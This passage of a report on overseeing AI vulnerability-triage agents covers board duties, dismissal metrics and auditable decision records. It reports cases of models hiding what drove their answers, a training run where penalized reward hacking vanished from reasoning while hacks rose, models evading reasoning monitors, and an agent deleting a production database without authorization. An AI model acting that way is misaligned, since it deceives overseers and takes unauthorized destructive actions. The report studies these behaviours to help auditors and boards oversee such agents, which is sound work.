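| NIST AI framework | Nobody by default | Voluntary | Encouraged | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| ISO 42001 | Companies that adopt it | Voluntary | No general duty | No general duty | Yes |

The AI Act comes closest to requiring an explanation of the model, but the people overseeing a system still need to understand what it can and can't do, not what every parameter contributes. They have to learn this largely from testing. A reviewer who knows that an agent wrongly dismisses three in four weak-encryption flaws can oversee it much better than one who has read a general description of neural networks.

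Surveys may have added to the confusion by treating auditability and explainability as one thing, as Kai's did. A company can have either without the other. A fluent rationale is an explanation, but it can't be audited if nobody can compare it with the original code. A fixed rule that merges findings at the same file and line needs hardly any explanation, and an auditor can rerun it.

A vendor that advertises explainable triage should be able to say which rule its explanations satisfy. Most companies will satisfy an auditor better with reasons an engineer can check and evidence of control than with a diagram of which words influenced the model. A customer, insurer or regulator may still ask for more in its contract or instructions.

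### What boards answer for

Several laws make boards responsible for the system that dismisses vulnerability findings, though boards don't approve individual dismissals. NIS2, an EU directive adopted in 2022, covers medium-sized and large organizations in important sectors such as energy, transport and health, as well as some smaller ones. It requires management bodies to approve and oversee cybersecurity measures and to take training, and it allows countries to hold these bodies liable for violations. The required measures include handling vulnerabilities and checking whether the measures work. Companies have to follow the national laws that implement the directive, and these laws differ in detail.

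DORA, the EU's digital resilience regulation, has applied to banks, insurers and other financial companies since January 2025. It makes a company's management body ultimately responsible for managing technology risk, so a bank that buys a triage agent can't pass that responsibility to the vendor.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted rules in 2023 that require listed companies to describe in their annual reports how the board oversees cybersecurity risk and what role management plays. The rules don't prescribe a particular form of oversight. A company that tells investors its experts review all vulnerabilities should check that this is still true after an agent starts closing them.

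These board provisions also require control. They make directors answer for whether the company manages its risks, but none requires directors to understand how a language model works. The National Association of Corporate Directors, a US membership body, similarly encourages boards to ask for cyber risk in financial terms. The Institute of Internal Auditors has a cybersecurity requirement covering governance, risk management and controls. Since February 2026, its members have had to apply it when they audit the subject. Internal auditors are well placed to check an agent's reported error rate because they don't report to the team that runs the agent.

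### What a board can usefully ask for

A board doesn't need the rationale for each dismissal. It can learn more from a few figures about the whole process, such as these invented ones for a quarter:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many dismissals took effect without review? | 3,000 of 4,000 (75%) |
| How often were they wrong? | One real flaw in a random sample of 300 |
| How many did the company later reverse? | Six |
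| Who allowed the agent to do this, and until when? | The head of product security, until March 31 |

One mistake in a sample of 300 dismissals suggests that about ten of the 3,000 were wrong, but the true number could be as high as 47. The board therefore needs the sample size as well as the error rate. It should also ask how serious the mistake was, since a flaw that exposes every customer's data matters more than one that exposes a test server.

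Reversals are harder to interpret. The example has six reversals but an estimated ten mistakes, probably because nobody has noticed the others. If reversals fell to zero next quarter, the agent might have improved, or engineers might have stopped checking. The board should therefore see how many dismissals people rechecked as well as how many they reversed.

The board can ask management who granted the agent its authority. If management can't name the person, the agent probably acquired that authority through a default setting. The board can then ask what loss the company expected from wrongly dismissing a vulnerability when it set the agent's error limit, and whether the measured error rate is within that limit.

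### How merges and dismissals change the count

Many boards also see a chart of open vulnerabilities. An agent can make that number fall quickly without anyone repairing anything. Suppose a company starts the month with 1,000 open findings and receives no new ones:

| | Open records |
|---|---|
| Start of month | 1,000 |
| Removed by merging duplicates | −250 |
| Dismissed as false or harmless | −300 |
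| Repaired | −50 |
| End of month | 400 |

The count has fallen by 60%, but only 50 of the 600 records were removed because a flaw was repaired. Most of the fall may be legitimate, since duplicates and false alarms never represented extra risk. But if 2% of the merges and 3% of the dismissals were wrong, up to 14 real flaws are still in the product and no longer on the chart.

Counting dismissals as closed findings would also raise the company's total for that month from 50 to 350. An agent that dismisses findings within minutes will sharply reduce the average time to closure, even if developers repair real flaws no faster. Boards should therefore see the time to repair confirmed flaws separately.

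Merging findings can make old flaws look new. If an agent adds a finding from 80 days ago to a record opened 10 days ago, and the record keeps its later date, a flaw that was overdue under a 30-day limit appears to be on time. The merged record should take the earliest date.

Companies may also have good reasons to count vulnerabilities differently. FedRAMP recommends grouping related vulnerabilities and applies its response rules to each group, so one provider may report a single group where another reports 50 separate flaws. A board would learn very little from comparing their totals. Even within one company, the chart needs a note in any month when the team changes its merging rules or lets the agent dismiss a new type of finding. Otherwise, a manager whose bonus depends on the number of open vulnerabilities could earn it by making the agent less cautious.

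## Recording a decision so that it can be checked

An auditor may ask why an agent dismissed a finding months earlier. By then the code may have changed and the engineers may have moved on, so whether anyone can answer depends on what the team stored at the time. The record might include an attack that anyone can rerun, the code and asset data behind the decision, or the weights behind a score, or it might contain only the agent's own rationale.

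### Four kinds of explanation

| Explanation | What a stranger can verify | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| A reproduction | The attack works on this version | Whether it matters in production; if the attack fails, whether another would work |
| Cited code and asset data | The lines exist and do what the agent claims | Whether the agent missed other code, and whether the asset data was true |
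| Weights of a scoring model | The inputs produce this score | Whether the inputs and weights make sense |
| The model's rationale | Each claim about the code, one at a time | Whether those claims led to the decision |

A successful reproduction is the best of these because the attack works regardless of the agent's reasoning. Trying to reproduce a flaw is much less useful for checking dismissals, since a failed attack rules out only that attack. Brinqa, whose software tests whether flaws are exploitable, says its own results cover only the techniques tried at the time.

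Cited evidence suits dismissals better, as in the earlier Java example, but someone has to open the file and check it. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that uses memory after freeing it. A model spotted the flaw but attributed it to the wrong line because an outdated comment suggested that a certain function freed the memory. Reading the function would show that it doesn't. The comment also misled a second model that was checking the explanation.

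With a scoring model, such as Mandiant's sample formula, someone who wasn't involved in the decision can recalculate the score. Recalculating it won't catch a wrong input, such as an inventory entry that lists the wrong kind of server. And if a language model supplied one of the inputs, the formula's weights don't explain why it produced that number.

### Why a rationale may leave out the cause

A reader can check whether a rationale's claims about the code are true, but it is much harder to detect when the stated reasons had little to do with the verdict. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it identifies every factor that mattered to the decision and correctly describes how those factors worked together. A language model's rationale may not meet that standard, because the verdict can depend on anything in the model's input, including things the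 rationale never mentions. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this as a shortcut from the prompt to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning. If an agent writes its verdict before its rationale, the rationale can't have caused the verdict.

Researchers test for this by planting hints. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's supposed opinion. In 10,506 cases, the model followed the hint to a wrong answer. Young then checked whether the model acknowledged the hint in its answer or in the "thinking" text it wrote first. Someone reading only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in more than half of the cases. In 11.8% of them, or about 1,240, neither text acknowledged the hint.

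*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a worse result, from a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models admitted relying on hints less than 20% of the time. The rate evidently depends on the model and the hint, so a team can't tell from either figure how often its own agent leaves out the cause. In triage, an agent might dismiss a finding mainly because a similar one was closed in an old ticket, then write a rationale that discusses only the code.

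Training can make the omissions more common. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacks (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly) reached the model's written reasoning. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent, while signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26%. Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought hacking was declining. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

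In a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google says it avoids training against its reasoning monitors for this reason. A security team could create a milder version of the problem by rewriting its agent's instructions until the rationales no longer worry reviewers.

Many teams can't store the model's full reasoning. Google's guide *Gemini thinking* says that developers receive only the final output by default, though they can turn on summaries of the model's thoughts. Google Cloud warns that some responses contain no thoughts even with the feature on. A log field called "reasoning" may therefore contain only a summary or be empty.

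### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Models often make false claims about the code even when their verdict is right. *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, mostly from 2025 or earlier, on real vulnerabilities and their repaired versions. Of 2,394 correct verdicts, 725 (30.3%) came with the wrong root cause. In one case, the program read past the end of a buffer in a call to `strncpy`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the code vulnerable but blamed a different function, `sprintf`, and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. A developer who followed that explanation would repair the wrong line. The 30.3% figure is approximate because GPT-5 judged the root causes, and it was wrong on 9% of the mismatches that experts checked.

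Hu and colleagues tested newer models and found that their explanations contained mistakes about equally often whether the verdict was right or wrong. For example, 39% of the structured explanations in both groups misstated how the code changed the state of memory. They also report in their summary that about 60% of correct verdicts came with fabricated or unverifiable claims, but the detailed results seem to differ between models. Claude Sonnet 5 cited outside knowledge, such as a published vulnerability, in 44% of its explanations, and 61% of those claims were wrong. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol almost never cited outside knowledge.

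*Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* (2026) reports much better results. Human evaluators gave full marks to 93.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's explanations, and models that were worse at finding flaws also explained them worse. The studies used different code and assessed different things, so a team should have engineers mark a sample of its own agent's rationales.

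### What rationales are still good for

A rationale is useful as a list of claims to check. Hu and colleagues make this easier by having the model fill in a form instead of writing prose. The form lists each variable, operation and change of state, and ordinary software compares most of the entries with the code. When this comparison found errors, a language model reading a conventional prose explanation missed them 86.8% of the time. However, the form and the explanation were separate answers about the same code, so some explanations may not have contained the same error.

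The form also has a place for assumptions, which are especially important in dismissals. Sonnet 5 classified one Linux function as safe on the assumption that, by "accepted kernel convention", other code would always pass it a valid value, but the model hadn't seen that code. A reviewer reading this in a paragraph of fluent prose could easily mistake the assumption for something the model had checked.

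A team can also test whether a rationale predicts what the agent will do. *Position* (2026) describes changing the factor cited as decisive and checking whether the decision changes accordingly. If the agent dismissed the Java warning because the program fetches the harmless value, the team can edit one key so that the program fetches the visitor's value, then run the agent again. If the agent still dismisses the warning, the stated reason probably didn't decide the first verdict. If it now accepts the warning, the result supports the rationale, though other factors may also have played a part.

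*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning is more trustworthy when the model needs it to solve the problem. The commentator Zvi similarly reports in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model can often evade monitoring of its reasoning when it has an incentive to, but then does worse on hard tasks. An agent tracing data through ten files probably needs its working notes, but the ticket usually contains the paragraph it writes at the end, which it doesn't need for the task.

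Asking the agent for an explanation later is even worse. TechRadar's *AI needs to show its work before it can fix vulnerabilities*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mondoo, describes an agent that deleted the production database of the company PocketOS in nine seconds. The agent later said it had guessed and acted without authorization, but nobody learned which assumption had led to the deletion. The article recommends that responders work from time-stamped commands and the system's state before and after each change.

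### The fields of a decision record

A decision record should let someone check the decision without asking the agent or the people who ran it.

| Field | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| Inputs as seen at the time | Code, tickets and inventories change, so today's versions may make a sound decision look wrong |
| Model and prompt version | If a version proves unreliable, the team can find every decision it made |
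| Score and threshold | They show whether the decision qualified to skip review |
| Evidence | An engineer can check it without trusting the agent |
| Action taken | The verdict may differ from what the software then did |
| Authority relied on | It shows who allowed this kind of decision, and within what limits |
| Reviewer | It separates decisions that a person examined from those that nobody did |
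| How to undo it | Whoever finds a mistake can reverse it quickly |

The authority field should list the specific policy clauses that produced each decision, not just the policy's name. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends storing these clauses so that people can trace a disputed decision to the rule responsible. If a clause is too broad, the team can then find every other dismissal that relied on it.

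Sources disagree on whether to keep the model's raw reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) leaves it out because it varies between providers and model versions, it raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. A reasonable compromise is to keep the short rationale with every decision and, where the contract allows, to keep the raw reasoning for a limited time. The raw reasoning may help engineers work out what went wrong, but an auditor shouldn't need it to check a dismissal.

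The agent must not be able to edit its own records. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker who takes over an agent could otherwise erase the evidence. One defense is a hash chain, in which each record includes a short fingerprint (a hash) calculated from the contents of the previous record. If someone changes an old record, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. An attacker could recalculate the whole chain, so the team should also keep recent hashes somewhere the agent can't reach. These checks can detect changes to a record, but they can't show that the original entry was true.

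### One dismissal, written out

This invented record concerns a version of the Java program from earlier, in a service that produces monthly reports.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | D-20417, June 2, 2026, 10:42 UTC |
| Finding | CodeQL warning: command injection, `ReportRunner.java`, line 50 |
| Inputs as seen | Code at commit 7c1e9a4; the scanner's warning; inventory entry of June 1 (internal server, no customer data); no earlier tickets. Copies in archive 20417 |
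| Model and prompt | Triage model, release of March 30, 2026; prompt 12; tool set 3 |
| Score and threshold | 0.98, against a threshold of 0.97. Basis: April test, no errors in 1,064 command injection dismissals above the threshold |
| Evidence | Line 47 stores the visitor's value under key A. Line 48 stores the fixed text "monthly" under key B. Line 49 fetches key B. Line 50 runs the result. Files opened: `ReportRunner.java`, `Settings.java` |
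| Assumption | No other code writes to this table |
| Rationale, written by the model | The command uses only the fixed text, so a visitor can't change it |
| Action taken | Closed the finding as false; sent no messages |
| Authority | Permission P-7, clause 2: may close command injection findings in internal Java services at or above the threshold. Granted by the head of product security, May 1 to July 31, 2026 |
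| Reviewer | None before closure; not in the June random sample |
| How to undo it | Reopen the ticket. The system should also reopen it if `ReportRunner.java` changes |

The reviewer field contains "none" because a blank could also mean somebody forgot to fill it in. The rationale has its own row so that nobody mistakes it for evidence.

### The auditor arrives six months later

In December, an auditor picks this record from a list of dismissals and first checks whether the agent was allowed to close the finding. The score was above the threshold, the flaw and the service fit clause 2, and the permission was in force on June 2. The auditor confirms this against the signed permission, because the agent's own entry doesn't prove that anyone granted it.

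Next, the auditor asks an engineer to open commit 7c1e9a4. The four lines do what the agent claimed. The engineer also searches that version for other code that writes to the table and finds none, so the assumption holds. The dismissal was right, and checking it took about ten minutes.

The engineer then opens the current version. In September, a developer changed line 49 to fetch key A. The program now runs whatever the visitor sends, so the old warning has become correct. The ticket should have reopened automatically when the file changed, but its history shows that it didn't. The team needs to fix both the flaw and the reopening safeguard. Without the saved commit, the auditor might have blamed the agent for a mistake it didn't make, and nobody would have checked the safeguard.

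The auditor can't tell from this record whether the same model would dismiss the finding again. The provider may have withdrawn that release, and even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same input. If the release is still available, the team can replay the archived inputs. Even if 20 runs all ended in dismissal, the true rate of other verdicts could still be as high as 14%.

The auditor also cannot tell what caused the verdict in June. The agent might have based it on line 49, or it might have closed the ticket because the server was internal and used line 49 only as a justification. Editing the key and rerunning the agent would give some evidence about how it behaves now.

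One record also can't show whether a score of 0.98 means a 98% chance of being right, or how many other dismissals were wrong. The April test and the random samples provide that information. The inventory entry shows what the agent was told about the server, but somebody has to check separately whether that information was true.

### What records cost

Storage is usually the smallest cost. If each archive takes 2 megabytes, a company that triages 100,000 findings a year needs 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Storing a commit number instead of a copy of the code saves space, but it works only if nobody deletes the repository or rewrites its history. It costs more to keep links between records that show which tool results or earlier decisions led to later ones, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls these links the most expensive part to record and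 search at scale.

Secrets are a bigger problem. An agent may read passwords in a settings file, customer data attached to a bug report, and details of unfixed flaws. An archive of everything it read would be valuable to an attacker. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) recommends redacting such material, limiting how long the company keeps it, or storing only a summary of where the information came from.

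Redaction has to happen before the software writes the record, because the team can't remove a password later if the storage prevents changes to old records. One solution is to encrypt each archive with its own key and delete the key when the retention period ends. The record and its hash remain, but nobody can read the archive. The team should avoid replacing a short password with a plain hash of it, since an attacker can hash likely passwords until one matches.

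Redaction also makes some decisions impossible to check. If a finding is dismissed because a password in the code is a harmless test value, a reviewer cannot confirm that from a record with the password blacked out. The team could keep the unredacted record in a restricted archive for the few people who may need to see it.

Long explanations take time to read, and more often they go unread. If an agent writes 300 words for each of 1,000 dismissals a month, reading them all at 250 words a minute takes 20 hours, not including time spent checking the code. A better ticket starts with the line of code that blocks the attack and puts the rest below it for readers who need it. In the invented record, the rationale is one sentence and the evidence is four.

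### What current products say they record

Cogent says its product records every inference with its confidence score and sources, along with a full timeline of the agent's investigation. For tickets, the company says it records the reasoning behind each draft, people's edits, the time of each approval, and which agent made each recommendation. When the product closes a ticket after a repair, it records the checks it ran and their results. This covers much of a decision record, but the published list doesn't include the model version, the prompt version, or a copy of the inputs as they were when the decision was made.

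Brinqa shows customers every weight and signal behind its exploitability score, and its validation agent logs which attack techniques it tried, when, and what happened. These records should let an auditor recalculate a ranking or repeat a test. Brinqa also says every recommendation traces back to source data, but if a recommendation links to an inventory that has since changed, the auditor would see the wrong evidence.

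These are marketing descriptions, and the products may record more or less than the descriptions list. A buyer can check by asking for the complete record of one dismissal from six months ago and giving it to an engineer who has never seen the finding.
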